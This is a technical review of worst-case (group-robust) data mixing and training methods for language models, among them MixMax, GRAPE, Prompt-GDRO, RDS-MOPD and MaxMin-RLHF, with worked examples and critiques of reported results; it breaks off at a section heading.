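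In an invented example, a model has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and its losses on two groups are $\sqrt{\theta}$ and $\sqrt{1-\theta}$. The robust choice is $\theta = 0.5$, where both losses are about 0.71. The gradient on an equal mixture is zero there because the average loss is at its maximum. Ordinary training on any mixture ends at 0 or 1, where one group has a loss of 1, so no choice of weights leads to the robust solution.

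### Optimizing over functions

*MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) avoids this problem by optimizing over the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The log loss is convex in the predictions even when it is not convex in the parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks can produce a useless network, but averaging their predicted probabilities always gives a valid prediction, with a log loss no higher than the average of the two losses. For instance, if two models assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the correct word, their average loss is 0.92, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

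Their minimax theorem covers a finite number of groups and any loss that is bounded, continuous and convex in the prediction. Let $f$ range over all functions with outputs within a fixed bound, and let $\lambda^*$ be the weights that solve

$$\max_\lambda \min_f \sum_g \lambda_g L_g(f).$$

Then some function that minimizes the loss on the mixture $\lambda^*$ also minimizes the largest group loss. With log loss (cross-entropy), the best function for a mixture is essentially unique, so any model that fits the hardest mixture perfectly is robust. Log loss is infinite when a model gives an outcome zero probability, so the theorem requires a lower limit on the predicted probabilities.

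The proof first swaps the minimum and the maximum using Sion's 1958 minimax theorem, which requires only one of the two sets to be compact. The set of weights on finitely many groups is compact, although the set of functions is not. Both orders therefore give the same value, $V$. A robust function has a loss of at most $V$ on every group, and therefore at most $V$ on the mixture $\lambda^*$. Since $V$ is the lowest loss any function can achieve on that mixture, the robust function is optimal there.

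For log loss, the best prediction on a mixture is the mixture of the groups' distributions, and its loss is the entropy of that mixture. Entropy is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum found in the search for $\lambda^*$ is also a global maximum.

### The MixMax algorithm

In practice nobody knows the groups' true distributions, so Thudi and Maddison estimate them with small models:

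1. Train a separate proxy model $f_g$ on each group.
2. Start with equal weights and blend the proxies' predictions, $f_\lambda(x) = \sum_g \lambda_g f_g(x)$. For a language model, $f_g(x)$ is the probability that proxy $g$ gives to the whole text $x$.
3. Compute the weighted loss of the blend on samples from every group. Multiply each weight by the exponential of the step size times the derivative of this loss with respect to that weight, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Repeat with the new blend.
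4. Train a new model on the final mixture, or use the blend itself as the model.

If the proxies are accurate, the derivative for group $g$ is $L_g(f_\lambda) - 1$, and the constant cancels when the weights are rescaled. The weights therefore follow the same exponential update as in group DRO. However, the blend adjusts to new weights immediately, while DoReMi's proxy takes one gradient step after each change and can fall far behind.

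This removes the optimization failure seen in DoReMi's larger proxies. It also takes little compute, since training a separate proxy on each group uses about as much as training one model of that size on all the data.

### The hardest mixture of text

The theorem lets us work out the worst-case mixture of text for a perfect model. If $p_g$ is the distribution of texts in domain $g$, the mixture is $p_\lambda = \sum_g \lambda_g p_g$. With raw loss, the hardest mixture maximizes the entropy $H(p_\lambda)$ of the mixed text. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid treat this as a general principle: under log loss, the distribution with the highest entropy is also the best prediction for the worst case.

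Excess loss over a perfect reference subtracts each domain's own entropy. The term is linear in the weights, so the problem remains concave, and it becomes

$$\max_\lambda \Big[ H(p_\lambda) - \sum_g \lambda_g H(p_g) \Big] = \max_\lambda I(G; X).$$

Here $I(G;X)$ is the mutual information between a domain $G$, drawn with probabilities $\lambda$, and a text $X$ from that domain. It measures how much a text reveals about its domain.

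This result from data compression is the redundancy-capacity theorem, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits to Gallager and Ryabko. Redundancy is the extra code length that results from encoding data without knowing its true distribution (*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*, 2017). Capacity is the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output. If the domain is the input and the text is the output, the lowest possible worst-case excess loss equals the capacity.

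In the earlier two-domain example, maximizing entropy makes all five sentences equally likely, and maximizing mutual information gives each domain half the weight. More generally, if no text appears in more than one domain, the mutual information is the entropy of the domain weights. It is largest when the weights are equal, where it is $\log m$ for $m$ domains.

Non-uniform weights lower the largest excess loss only when domains overlap. Suppose that two of three domains are identical and the third shares no text with them. Uniform sampling gives the duplicated text two thirds of the weight, and the third domain has an excess loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The worst-case mixture gives the identical pair a combined weight of one half, which lowers the largest excess loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A domain that is an exact blend of the others needs no weight. To the extent that general web pages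 are such a blend, a perfect model would need few of them, whereas DoReMi gave 61% of the weight to Pile-CC, which consists of web pages.

### Why perfect models hardly need a good mixture

The losses in this calculation are per text, so they are tiny per token. A perfectly fitted mixture gives every text from domain $g$ at least $\lambda_g$ times its probability under that domain alone, so the excess loss is at most $\log(1/\lambda_g)$. For PhilPapers, which makes up 0.3% of The Pile, this bound is 5.8 nats per text, or less than 0.006 nats per token for texts of 1,024 tokens.

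DoReMi's weights, by comparison, lowered the average loss of the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.24 nats per token. Almost all of that gain must come from limited data, limited capacity or unfinished training. The function-space theorem excludes all three by assuming a perfect fit. It guarantees that the hardest mixture is the right one for a perfect model, but such a model would do well with nearly any training mixture that includes every domain.

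The raw-loss objective favors unpredictable domains too strongly to be workable on long texts. If two domains share no text and one is harder to predict by 0.1 nats per token, then over 1,024 tokens the harder domain gets about $10^{44}$ times the weight of the other. A perfect model would still learn the easier domain from its tiny share, with an excess loss of only 0.1 nats per token, but a real training run would never sample that domain.

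Excess loss avoids this collapse, and MixMax could use it with almost no extra computation, because each domain's own proxy gives an estimate of that domain's entropy. For long texts that clearly belong to one domain, however, the result would be close to uniform sampling. Thudi and Maddison did not test this version.

### Experiments with MixMax

Thudi and Maddison tested MixMax on sequences of one to ten tokens from a vocabulary of four. Each group was a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. They drew three chains at random, trained tiny two-layer transformers as proxies, and repeated the experiment at five levels of similarity between the chains. They judged each mixture by the worst-group loss of its exact optimal predictor, so errors in training a final model could not affect the comparison.

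MixMax found better mixtures than uniform sampling, DoReMi and group DRO at every level, and came close to the result with the true probabilities. Its advantage was largest when the chains were least similar. Group DRO's average weights did about as well as equal weights. A blend of MixMax's three proxies also beat the model that group DRO trained with similar compute.

The comparison was not quite fair to DoReMi, which minimizes excess loss, because the test measured raw loss. The two losses are more likely to have different best mixtures when the chains are dissimilar, so part of the gap may come from the different objectives. Thudi and Maddison also chose each method's settings by its loss on the test set.

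A second set of experiments used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict income from census data and attractiveness labels from annotated celebrity photographs. The census data was grouped by race or sex, and the photographs by youth or pale skin. Thudi and Maddison compared MixMax with giving each group equal total weight, the counterpart of uniform sampling. MixMax clearly raised worst-group accuracy in four of 12 settings, by 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points, and changed it by no more than 0.4 points in the others. The largest gain was from 53.8% to 57.0%, on photographs grouped by youth with only five input features.

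MixMax tended to help more where separate models for each group had a larger advantage over the balanced model. An exception was income data grouped by race with a single feature, where separate models reached 60.0% in the worst group, while MixMax and balancing both reached 53.7%.

Thudi and Maddison expect MixMax to scale directly to language models. When groups differ in their inputs, the method must also estimate how common each input is in each group, which takes a lot of data in high dimensions. A language model that predicts whole texts has no separate inputs, so MixMax does not need this estimate.

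The closest test on real text is *MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with a different objective. It chooses the blend of proxies with the lowest loss on one target task. The researchers trained a proxy on each of SlimPajama's seven domains, using in total 1% of the compute needed to train a 160-million-parameter model. The resulting mixtures also worked for a 410-million-parameter model, lowering its loss by 1% to 5% on three question-answering tasks and a collection of mathematical web pages. Giving the proxies 100 times as much training did not improve the mixtures much.

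This is encouraging for blending weak proxies, but the result may not hold for the worst case. MixMin evaluates every blend on the same target text, while MixMax compares losses between domains. If MixMax uses raw loss, a high value can come from either unpredictable text or a poor proxy, so a domain would gain weight just because its proxy had learned little.

### GRAPE: the worst case over target tasks

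DoReMi and MixMax use the same domains as training sources and as the groups to protect. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) separates these roles. Developers choose a set of target tasks, each with a small validation set, and the method adjusts the mix of training domains to help whichever task is improving most slowly. GRAPE builds on the gradient comparisons in DoGE, an earlier method that Fan and Jaggi also developed.

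If $\ell_n$ is the loss on task $n$, its rate of improvement over one training step is

$$r_n = \frac{\ell_n(\theta_t) - \ell_n(\theta_{t+1})}{\ell_n(\theta_t)}.$$

Suppose two tasks have losses of 4.0 and 2.0, and a step lowers both by 0.04. Relative to their current losses, the tasks improve by 1% and 2%, so the first counts as slower. The objective is to choose domain weights that maximize the lowest rate of improvement.

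GRAPE keeps two sets of weights, $z_n$ for the tasks and $p_k$ for the domains, and starts both from equal values. Every 100 steps it updates the task weights and then the domain weights:

$$z_n^{\text{new}} \propto z_n \exp\big(-\eta_z\, \nabla \log \ell_n \cdot \nabla L\big), \qquad p_k^{\text{new}} \propto p_k \exp\Big(\eta_p\, \nabla L_k \cdot \sum_n z_n \nabla \log \ell_n\Big).$$

$\nabla L$ is the gradient on the current training mixture and $\nabla L_k$ is the gradient on domain $k$. To a first approximation, $\nabla \log \ell_n \cdot \nabla L$ is proportional to the task's rate of improvement, so the first update raises the weight of tasks that the current mixture helps least. The second update favours domains whose gradients point in a direction that helps those tasks. If every task kept the same weight, the method would be the same as DoGE except that it divides by the task's loss.

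GRAPE does all of this during the main training run, so it needs no reference or proxy model and does not have to assume that domain weights found with a small model suit a large one. The groups to protect also do not have to be domains. A developer could choose a dialect as a target even if its texts are scattered through a web corpus, but GRAPE could improve performance on that dialect only by giving more weight to whole domains that contain useful text.

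GRAPE adds the assumption that a task improving slowly needs more weight. The mixture may be neglecting the task, but its loss may also be close to the irreducible level already. GRAPE increases the task's weight either way, so it loses some of the protection that excess loss provides. A task near its irreducible loss has a gradient near zero, so it does not push the domain weights in any particular direction. But as it takes task weight from the other tasks, the domain weights may stop responding to them.

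The convergence proof does not settle this. It assumes that losses are strongly convex, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, and that the weight moves to the task with the highest loss. But the update shifts weight toward tasks that are improving slowly, and the task with the highest loss may be improving quickly.

### Results on six reasoning tasks

Fan and colleagues trained models on SlimPajama's seven domains and on ClimbLab, a corpus divided into 20 clusters by topic. The targets were six sets of multiple-choice questions on science, logic, physical reasoning and common sense. The table shows average accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt.

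| Corpus and model size | Uniform sampling (%) | RegMix (%) | DoGE (%) | GRAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimbLab, 125M | 40.9 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 44.2 |
| ClimbLab, 0.7B | 48.1 | – | 48.7 | 49.6 |
| SlimPajama, 125M | 35.8 | 36.0 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| SlimPajama, 0.7B | 41.6 | – | 42.2 | 42.9 |

DoGE is the most informative baseline because it also used the target tasks but weighted them equally. The difference of 0.3 to 1.7 points between DoGE and GRAPE is therefore the best estimate of what the worst-case task weights add. Fan and colleagues give no error bars for these scores and did not compare GRAPE with DoReMi.

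Average accuracy is a poor measure of worst-case performance, especially since small models score close to chance on several tasks. With the smaller ClimbLab model, about two thirds of GRAPE's gain over uniform sampling came from two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ.

The task losses are better evidence. For the small SlimPajama model, the highest loss on any of the six tasks was 4.19 nats per token with GRAPE, 4.36 with RegMix, 4.51 with DoGE and 4.92 with uniform sampling. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 sets of targets, some of which included programming, mathematics or medicine, and GRAPE had a lower worst-task loss than DoGE and uniform sampling in all 12.

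This supports a worst-case objective more directly than DoReMi does, but it should be read with caution. GRAPE's average loss on the six tasks was also 0.27 nats lower than DoGE's, even though DoGE aims to minimize the average. DoGE's mixture was evidently not the best one for its own objective, so a different step size might have narrowed the gap, and Fan and colleagues did not search the settings thoroughly.

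Their tables are also inconsistent. For the same six targets, uniform sampling has a worst-task loss of 4.92 in one table and 4.66 in another, and four of its task losses appear under different task names in two tables. GRAPE's worst-task loss is lower than both values, but its results on individual tasks are unreliable.

How progress is measured seems to matter less than the use of task weights. Fan and colleagues also tried the absolute drop in loss and the drop divided by a running average of past losses. Across the 12 sets, the worst-task losses of the three versions differed by at most 0.18 nats, while the original version beat uniform sampling by at least 0.36 nats.

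With 0.7-billion-parameter models on ClimbLab, GRAPE reached the final accuracy of uniform sampling with about 40% fewer training tokens. However, its updates require extra gradients, one for each task and domain plus one for each of the two current mixtures. Fan and colleagues estimate 15% more gradient computation for SlimPajama and about 25% more memory. More domains allow finer adjustments but require more computation per update. By the same formula, ClimbLab's 20 domains add 28% more computation, so using 40% fewer tokens would save roughly 23% of the compute.

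### Eight languages without training text

In another experiment, the training domains were Wikipedia articles in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian. The targets were eight other languages: Catalan, Danish, Dutch, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Turkish and Ukrainian. The model never trained on these eight, so it could improve on them only through what they share with the six training languages.

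GRAPE had a lower loss than uniform sampling and DoGE on all eight target languages. Fan and colleagues report a gain in learning speed of at least 60%. RegMix, which they set to minimize the average loss over the targets, improved Catalan, Polish, Portuguese and Ukrainian somewhat but made Danish and Dutch worse. A worst-case objective should prevent this kind of trade-off, and GRAPE's did in this experiment.

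GRAPE often gave more weight to source languages from the same family as the target languages it prioritized. Early in training, it prioritized Ukrainian and Romanian, and the shares of Russian and Italian rose. Turkish, which has no close relative among the sources, kept a high task weight for much of the run, while GRAPE increased the shares of German and French. Fan and colleagues suggest that similar sentence structure may explain this choice, but they did not test it.

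The setting is artificial because Polish, Portuguese and Dutch, which Fan and colleagues call low-resource languages, have plenty of text, and a developer who wanted a model to handle them would include it in the training data. For a language that really has little text, GRAPE can choose the most helpful of the available sources, but it cannot make up for the lack of a related one. The language's task weight may then stay high without much benefit to its speakers.

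## Group DRO in reinforcement learning and distillation for reasoning

GRAPE gives more weight to tasks that improve slowly, and two methods from 2026 move further from fixed groups and raw loss. One groups problems by how often the model currently solves them. The other trains a student model on the domains of several specialist teachers, and counts a domain as worst when the student falls below its own best level there. Both methods raised average test scores, but there is little evidence that protecting the worst group caused the gains. Neither prioritizes material on which the model has never made progress.

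### Learning from several answers to one problem

The first method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, called rollouts, and a program rewards the correct ones. Each answer then gets an advantage, its reward $r_j$ compared with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for that prompt:

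$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The "group" in GRPO is the set of rollouts for one prompt and is unrelated to the groups in group DRO.

In GRPO, if a prompt's rollouts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Four rollouts have an 87.5% chance of including both right and wrong answers if the model solves the problem half the time, but only a 4% chance if it solves it 1% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore concentrates full-strength GRPO updates on problems with success rates between 20% and 80%, where eight rollouts are mixed at least 83% of the time.

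With many rollouts per prompt, a prompt's share of the gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is its success rate, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Without the division by $\sigma$, it would be proportional to $p(1-p)$, which falls off faster as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Both are zero for a prompt the model never solves.

### Groups that change as the model learns

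In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into ten bins during training, based on each prompt's pass@8 over its most recent appearances. Pass@8 is how often at least one of eight answers is correct. Bin 0 holds prompts with a pass@8 below 10%, and bin 9 holds those at 90% or above. A prompt changes bins only when its pass@8 is clearly past the boundary, so that chance does not keep moving it back and forth. Training samples only four rollouts per prompt by default, and the paper does not explain where the eight answers come from.

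If a single answer is correct with probability $p$, then pass@8 is $1-(1-p)^8$, which can be high even when $p$ is low. Bins 6 to 8 correspond to values of $p$ between about 11% and 25%, and bin 0 to values below 1.3%. Bin 9 covers 25% to 100%, so it mixes solved problems with many of those from which GRPO learns most reliably.

These bins need no labels, but they weaken group DRO's guarantee, which covers mixtures of fixed groups. Bin 0 has a low success rate by definition, so the model improves by moving prompts out of it. The guarantee also doesn't protect individual subjects such as geometry, because their problems are spread over several bins.

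### Prompt-GDRO and the correction for frequency

Prompt-GDRO changes how strongly each bin influences the model. It keeps a running average $S_b$ of the GRPO loss in bin $b$ and multiplies the advantages of that bin's prompts by

$$\omega_b = \exp(\eta\, S_b),$$

with $\eta = 0.65$ and an upper limit of 15. The averaging lets a bin gain weight when its loss stays high, and dampens the effect of a single noisy batch.

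The score uses the average loss per prompt because a total would favour common bins. Suppose one bin has 205 prompts in a batch of 256, with an average loss of 0.1, and another has 13 prompts with an average loss of 0.3. The total losses would be 20.5 and 3.9, so the easier bin would get more weight just because it is larger.

Panaganti and colleagues also divide the score by the bin's share of the batch, which seems to correct for frequency twice. In the example, the common bin makes up about 80% of the batch and the rare one about 5%. If the averages were reversed, so that the common bin had the higher loss, the rare bin would still score higher after the division, at about 2 compared with 0.4. A bin can therefore gain weight because it is rare, whether or not its problems are hard.

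The GRPO loss is also a poor measure of how often the model fails. Advantages for one prompt always average to zero, so whatever the success rate, the main part of the loss is zero until the policy moves away from the version that generated the rollouts. The remaining part is a small penalty for departing from the initial model.

Late in training, the weights peaked at bins 6 to 8, which contain hard problems that the model sometimes solves, rather than the ones it fails most often. Panaganti and colleagues call these problems the "learnable frontier", although parts of the paper also describe the highest bins as the hardest.

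### Rollout-GDRO and the sampling budget

Rollout-GDRO varies the number of rollouts instead of the weights. Each bin gets between 2 and 12 rollouts per prompt, and the batch average is four, as in ordinary GRPO. The algorithm learns from past losses which rollout counts work well in each bin, and applies a penalty per rollout that rises when the batch exceeds its budget. It then searches for the most promising combination of counts that meets the budget exactly.

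The theoretical argument for allocating rollouts unevenly is that it reduces noise in the gradient. If the noise in bin $b$ has variance $v_b/n_b$ with $n_b$ rollouts, the total noise for a fixed number of rollouts is smallest when $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. Suppose half the prompts have $v = 1$ and the other half have $v = 9$. Giving each prompt in the first half two rollouts and each in the second half six, instead of four each, lowers the average variance from 1.25 to 1.00, the minimum. Rollout-GDRO reduced the average standard error by an estimated 23% to 37% compared with equal allocation, based on the training logs.

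Despite its name, this method seeks the allocation with the best average result across the batch, not the best worst-case result. The square-root rule likewise minimizes average noise. A problem that the model never solves always has a gradient of zero, so it has no noise to reduce and the rule gives it the fewest rollouts. That makes a first success less likely. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 2% with two rollouts and 11% with 12.

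The observed allocation appears to follow this pattern. The paper's opening figure shows rollouts moving away from bin 0. This bin is labeled "solved tasks" in the caption, but the paper defines it as containing prompts that the model almost never solves.

The paper also overstates the size of the shift. It reports that over 80% of the 4-billion-parameter model's rollouts went to bins holding less than 20% of the prompts. With at most 12 rollouts per prompt and an average of four, the true share cannot exceed 60%. The higher figure probably comes from adding up rollouts per prompt across bins without weighting by the number of prompts in each.

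### Results for three model sizes

Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3-Base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested each method separately. The table shows pass@8 and the average accuracy of single answers over six sets of benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

| Model size | Measure (%) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | pass@8 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
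| 1.7B | single answers | 25.8 | 29.7 | 30.0 |
| 4B | pass@8 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 4B | single answers | 38.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| 8B | pass@8 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| 8B | single answers | 43.6 | 46.9 | 46.1 |

The paper's headline gains in pass@8, up to 13.13% for Prompt-GDRO and 10.64% for Rollout-GDRO, are relative and amount to 7.4 percentage points on the 4B model and 5.4 on the 1.7B model. Single-answer accuracy also rose on every benchmark at every size, though unevenly. With Prompt-GDRO, the smallest model gained 12.6 points on MATH 500 but only 0.05 on Minerva, another mathematics test.

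The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It also does not compare the method with weighting all bins equally, or with dropping prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested all the components and their interactions.

The best evidence for robustness comes from a smaller test on the MATH benchmark. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The simpler version focused on about 12 groups and Prompt-GDRO on about 24. These groups are too numerous to be the ten success-rate bins, so they are probably fixed categories such as subject and difficulty level. If so, Prompt-GDRO improved accuracy on a group that could have been defined before training.

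### Problems the model never solves

Prompt-GDRO cannot learn from a problem whose rollouts all fail, because the advantages are zero and remain zero even when multiplied by a weight of 15. The model can become able to solve such a problem only through what it learns from other problems. About 45% of prompts were still in bin 0 at the end of the 1.7B run, while bin 0 had almost emptied by step 430 of the 8B run. The paper does not show how many prompts would have left bin 0 under ordinary GRPO.

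Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, note that a task the model fails completely can have the same GRPO loss as one it has mastered. They treat whole tasks, such as number puzzles and logic puzzles, as groups and base the weights on rewards rather than loss. Unsolved tasks then gain weight, but strict worst-case training put nearly all the weight on one task at a time and neglected the others. To prevent this, they set the weights using both each task's reward and its recent improvement.

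They also change how batches are built, since a high weight has little effect if most of a task's prompts give no gradient. If two tasks have 128 prompts each in a batch, and 80% of the first task's prompts and 20% of the second's give no gradient, only about 26 useful prompts remain from the first task and 102 from the second. The sampler restores the intended proportions among the useful prompts.

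On the worst task, this method was 16 to 28 percentage points more accurate than GRPO and 6 points more accurate than DAPO. The comparison with DAPO is more informative about worst-case weighting, because DAPO filters out useless prompts but does not protect weak tasks. However, the method protects each task only as a whole, and its sampler leaves out the prompts that the model never solves.

### Distillation from several teachers

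In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter student with three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. The student writes an answer, and the loss is the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the teacher for that domain at every token. A wrong answer therefore still gives a learning signal, unlike in GRPO, though the student may just learn to fail in the same way as its teacher.

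To divide a limited number of prompts among the domains, Chen and colleagues first tried ordinary group DRO, with each domain's loss divided by its initial level. They found three ways this becomes unstable and designed RDS-MOPD to correct each one.

Noise often determines which domain looks worst. In one run, the worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps, and on most steps the gap between it and the next-worst domain was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. RDS-MOPD starts from a provisional mixture that favours domains whose remaining loss is large and falling quickly. When the differences between domains are within the noise, it moves this mixture towards equal shares.

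A brief spike in loss can also have a lasting effect on the weights, because each update starts from the previous weights. In the same run, the loss on code jumped to about 30 times its usual level. The weight of code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high after the spike passed. RDS-MOPD limits each new loss to between 0.61 and 1.65 times the recent median, and recomputes the mixture at every update instead of accumulating changes.

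The last problem is that a high loss may only mean that a domain is hard to imitate. Suppose the loss on one domain falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and then rises to 0.3, while the loss on another falls only from 1.0 to 0.6. Group DRO gives more weight to the second domain, although only the first is getting worse. RDS-MOPD measures how far each domain's loss has risen above its lowest value so far, and raises the domain's weight by up to a factor of two before rescaling.

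In effect, this protects against forgetting. A domain on which the student has never improved is always at its best level, so it gets no extra weight. Its loss is not falling, so it also gets a small share of the provisional mixture. If the other two domains are improving equally fast, the stuck one receives about 14% of the prompts. GRAPE would instead give such a domain more weight.

### Results and the effect of the worst-case step

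The comparison includes two earlier methods that adjust the mixture according to training progress. Open-MOPD balances the amount of text per domain and follows the remaining losses, while D³-MOPD favours domains with a large loss that is falling fast. Each domain's score below is the average of two benchmarks, and scores for the trained mixtures are also averaged over three runs.

| Model or method | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Instructions (%) |
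|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.1 | 15.7 | 42.7 |
| Each domain's own teacher | 24.4 | 22.5 | 48.0 |
| Fixed mixture | 23.3 | 21.4 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary group DRO | 24.3 | 22.7 | 48.7 |
| Open-MOPD | 24.7 | 22.4 | 49.0 |
| D³-MOPD | 24.8 | 22.6 | 48.8 |
| RDS-MOPD | 26.4 | 23.4 | 48.9 |

RDS-MOPD had the best score on five of the six benchmarks. It beat the teacher by at least 0.9 points in every domain, whereas ordinary group DRO and Open-MOPD each fell slightly short of the teacher in one domain. Ordinary group DRO rescaled the losses, while RDS-MOPD changed how many prompts came from each domain. This may explain part of the gap between them, because Chen and colleagues say that rescaling amplifies noise, and Xie and colleagues suspected the same of DoReMi's proxy models.

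Another test added noise to the code teacher's scores from step 30 onwards. RDS-MOPD kept the share of code at about a third, while D³-MOPD cut it to 18%. After 60 steps, RDS-MOPD had the lower loss on both code and mathematics. The test was short and had no benchmark scores. A smaller share might also be the better response when a teacher is permanently wrong.

The ablations test the worst-case step separately from the handling of noise. The full method averaged 32.9% over the six benchmarks, compared with 32.3% without the adjustment for noise and 32.6% without the limit on spikes. Removing the extra weight for domains that are getting worse did not change the average. It reduced the weakest domain's lead over its teacher from 0.9 points to 0.8, and raised the score on IFEval, one of the instruction tests, by a point. Each variant had only one run, so the ablations could have missed small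 effects, but most of the measurable benefit came from a steadier schedule based on progress.

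## MaxMin-RLHF: raising the reward of the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied worst-case training to the preferences of people who disagree about which answers are better. The method sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each group, and trains a single policy to raise the lowest group reward. In tests with simulated annotators, minority groups did better than under standard RLHF on lopsided data. The gain over standard RLHF on balanced data was small enough to be due to chance. The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but pairwise comparisons provide no common zero point.

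### What one reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons, and its members prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_u$. In the pooled data, the probability is then

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted predictions equal this weighted average. If an 80% majority prefers answer A to B with probability 0.9 and the minority does so with probability 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.76. A's reward then exceeds B's by $\ln(0.76/0.24) \approx 1.15$. With a separate reward model for each group, the difference would be 2.20 for the majority and −1.39 for the minority.

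The pooled model averages probabilities rather than rewards, and the two averages can favour different answers. Suppose 80% of annotators choose A 65% of the time, and the other 20% choose B 98% of the time. The average reward favours B by 0.28, but the pooled probability of A is 0.524, so the fitted reward favours A by 0.10. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. The same 52.4% could come from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent. The paper also shows that DPO's policy follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often it beats the others.

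*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses three answers to illustrate what is lost by pooling preferences. Half the population gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so B can't be identified as a compromise from the pooled data, and a chance imbalance can tip the choice to A or C. The ties with B depend on its reward being exactly 0.5. If both halves gave B a reward of 0.8, it would win 57% of pooled comparisons against either alternative. A policy that picks A or C by coin toss would give both halves the same expected reward as B, 0.5, but Zhong and colleagues exclude such policies here by allowing only one fixed answer per prompt.

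### The lower bound and the meaning of "impossibility"

Chakraborty and colleagues measure the harm to a group by its alignment gap. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the usual RLHF objective with group $u$'s own reward. If $\pi_u$ is the best policy for the group and $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the policy trained on the pooled reward, the gap is $F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

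$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi} \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}.$$

The guaranteed gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. Distinctiveness, $\epsilon$, depends on the total variation distance between groups. For a choice between two answers, this distance is the difference between two groups' probabilities of picking the first one. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. With more, it is the distance from $u$ to some other group $j$, minus the largest distance from $j$ to any group except $u$.

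The other constants come from the assumption that rewards are linear in known features of the prompt and answer. $D$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. The theorem also assumes that data is unlimited, that $\epsilon$ is positive, and that every possible answer has probability at least $c$, with $L_\pi = 1/c$. If three groups are all equally far apart, $\epsilon$ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

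The proof starts from the pooled preference probabilities, which differ from the group's own by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. Because the features are bounded, the probabilities can change only so much with the reward parameters, so the pooled and group parameters must be at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))/4D$ apart. Different parameters give different rewards and therefore different policies, and any policy other than $\pi_u$ scores lower on the group's objective.

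There are two mistakes in the last part. The gap depends on the square of the distance between the parameters, but the final line leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ unsquared, which makes the bound too large. For $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a group share of 20%, the factor should be 0.16 instead of 0.4. The proof also drops the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ when it converts rewards to policies. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, so different rewards can lead to the same policy.

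The qualitative conclusion survives, because the exact solution used in DPO leads to a simple identity:

$$\text{Gap}_u = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_u\big).$$

A group's gap is zero only if the pooled policy is the best policy for that group. In the example with 80% and 20% shares, let the reference policy give A and B equal probability. With $\beta = 1$, the pooled policy picks A 76% of the time, and the gap is 0.08 for the majority and 0.73 for the minority. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy almost always picks A. The majority's gap is then close to zero, while the minority's is 1.39, the full difference between its rewards for the two answers.

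The theorem's bound is numerically useless for language models because it is proportional to the probability of the least likely answer. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ answers of 100 tokens, so that probability is at most $10^{-450}$.

"Impossibility" here means that a policy trained on one pooled reward cannot be the best possible policy for a group whose preferences differ from the pooled average. This applies to the majority too, although the policy usually falls short by less for them. The theorem does not rule out a single policy that everyone finds acceptable, and it does not show that max-min training is better. No single policy can be the best for two groups whose best policies differ, so MaxMin-RLHF can only change how the shortfall is divided between them.

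### Finding groups without labels

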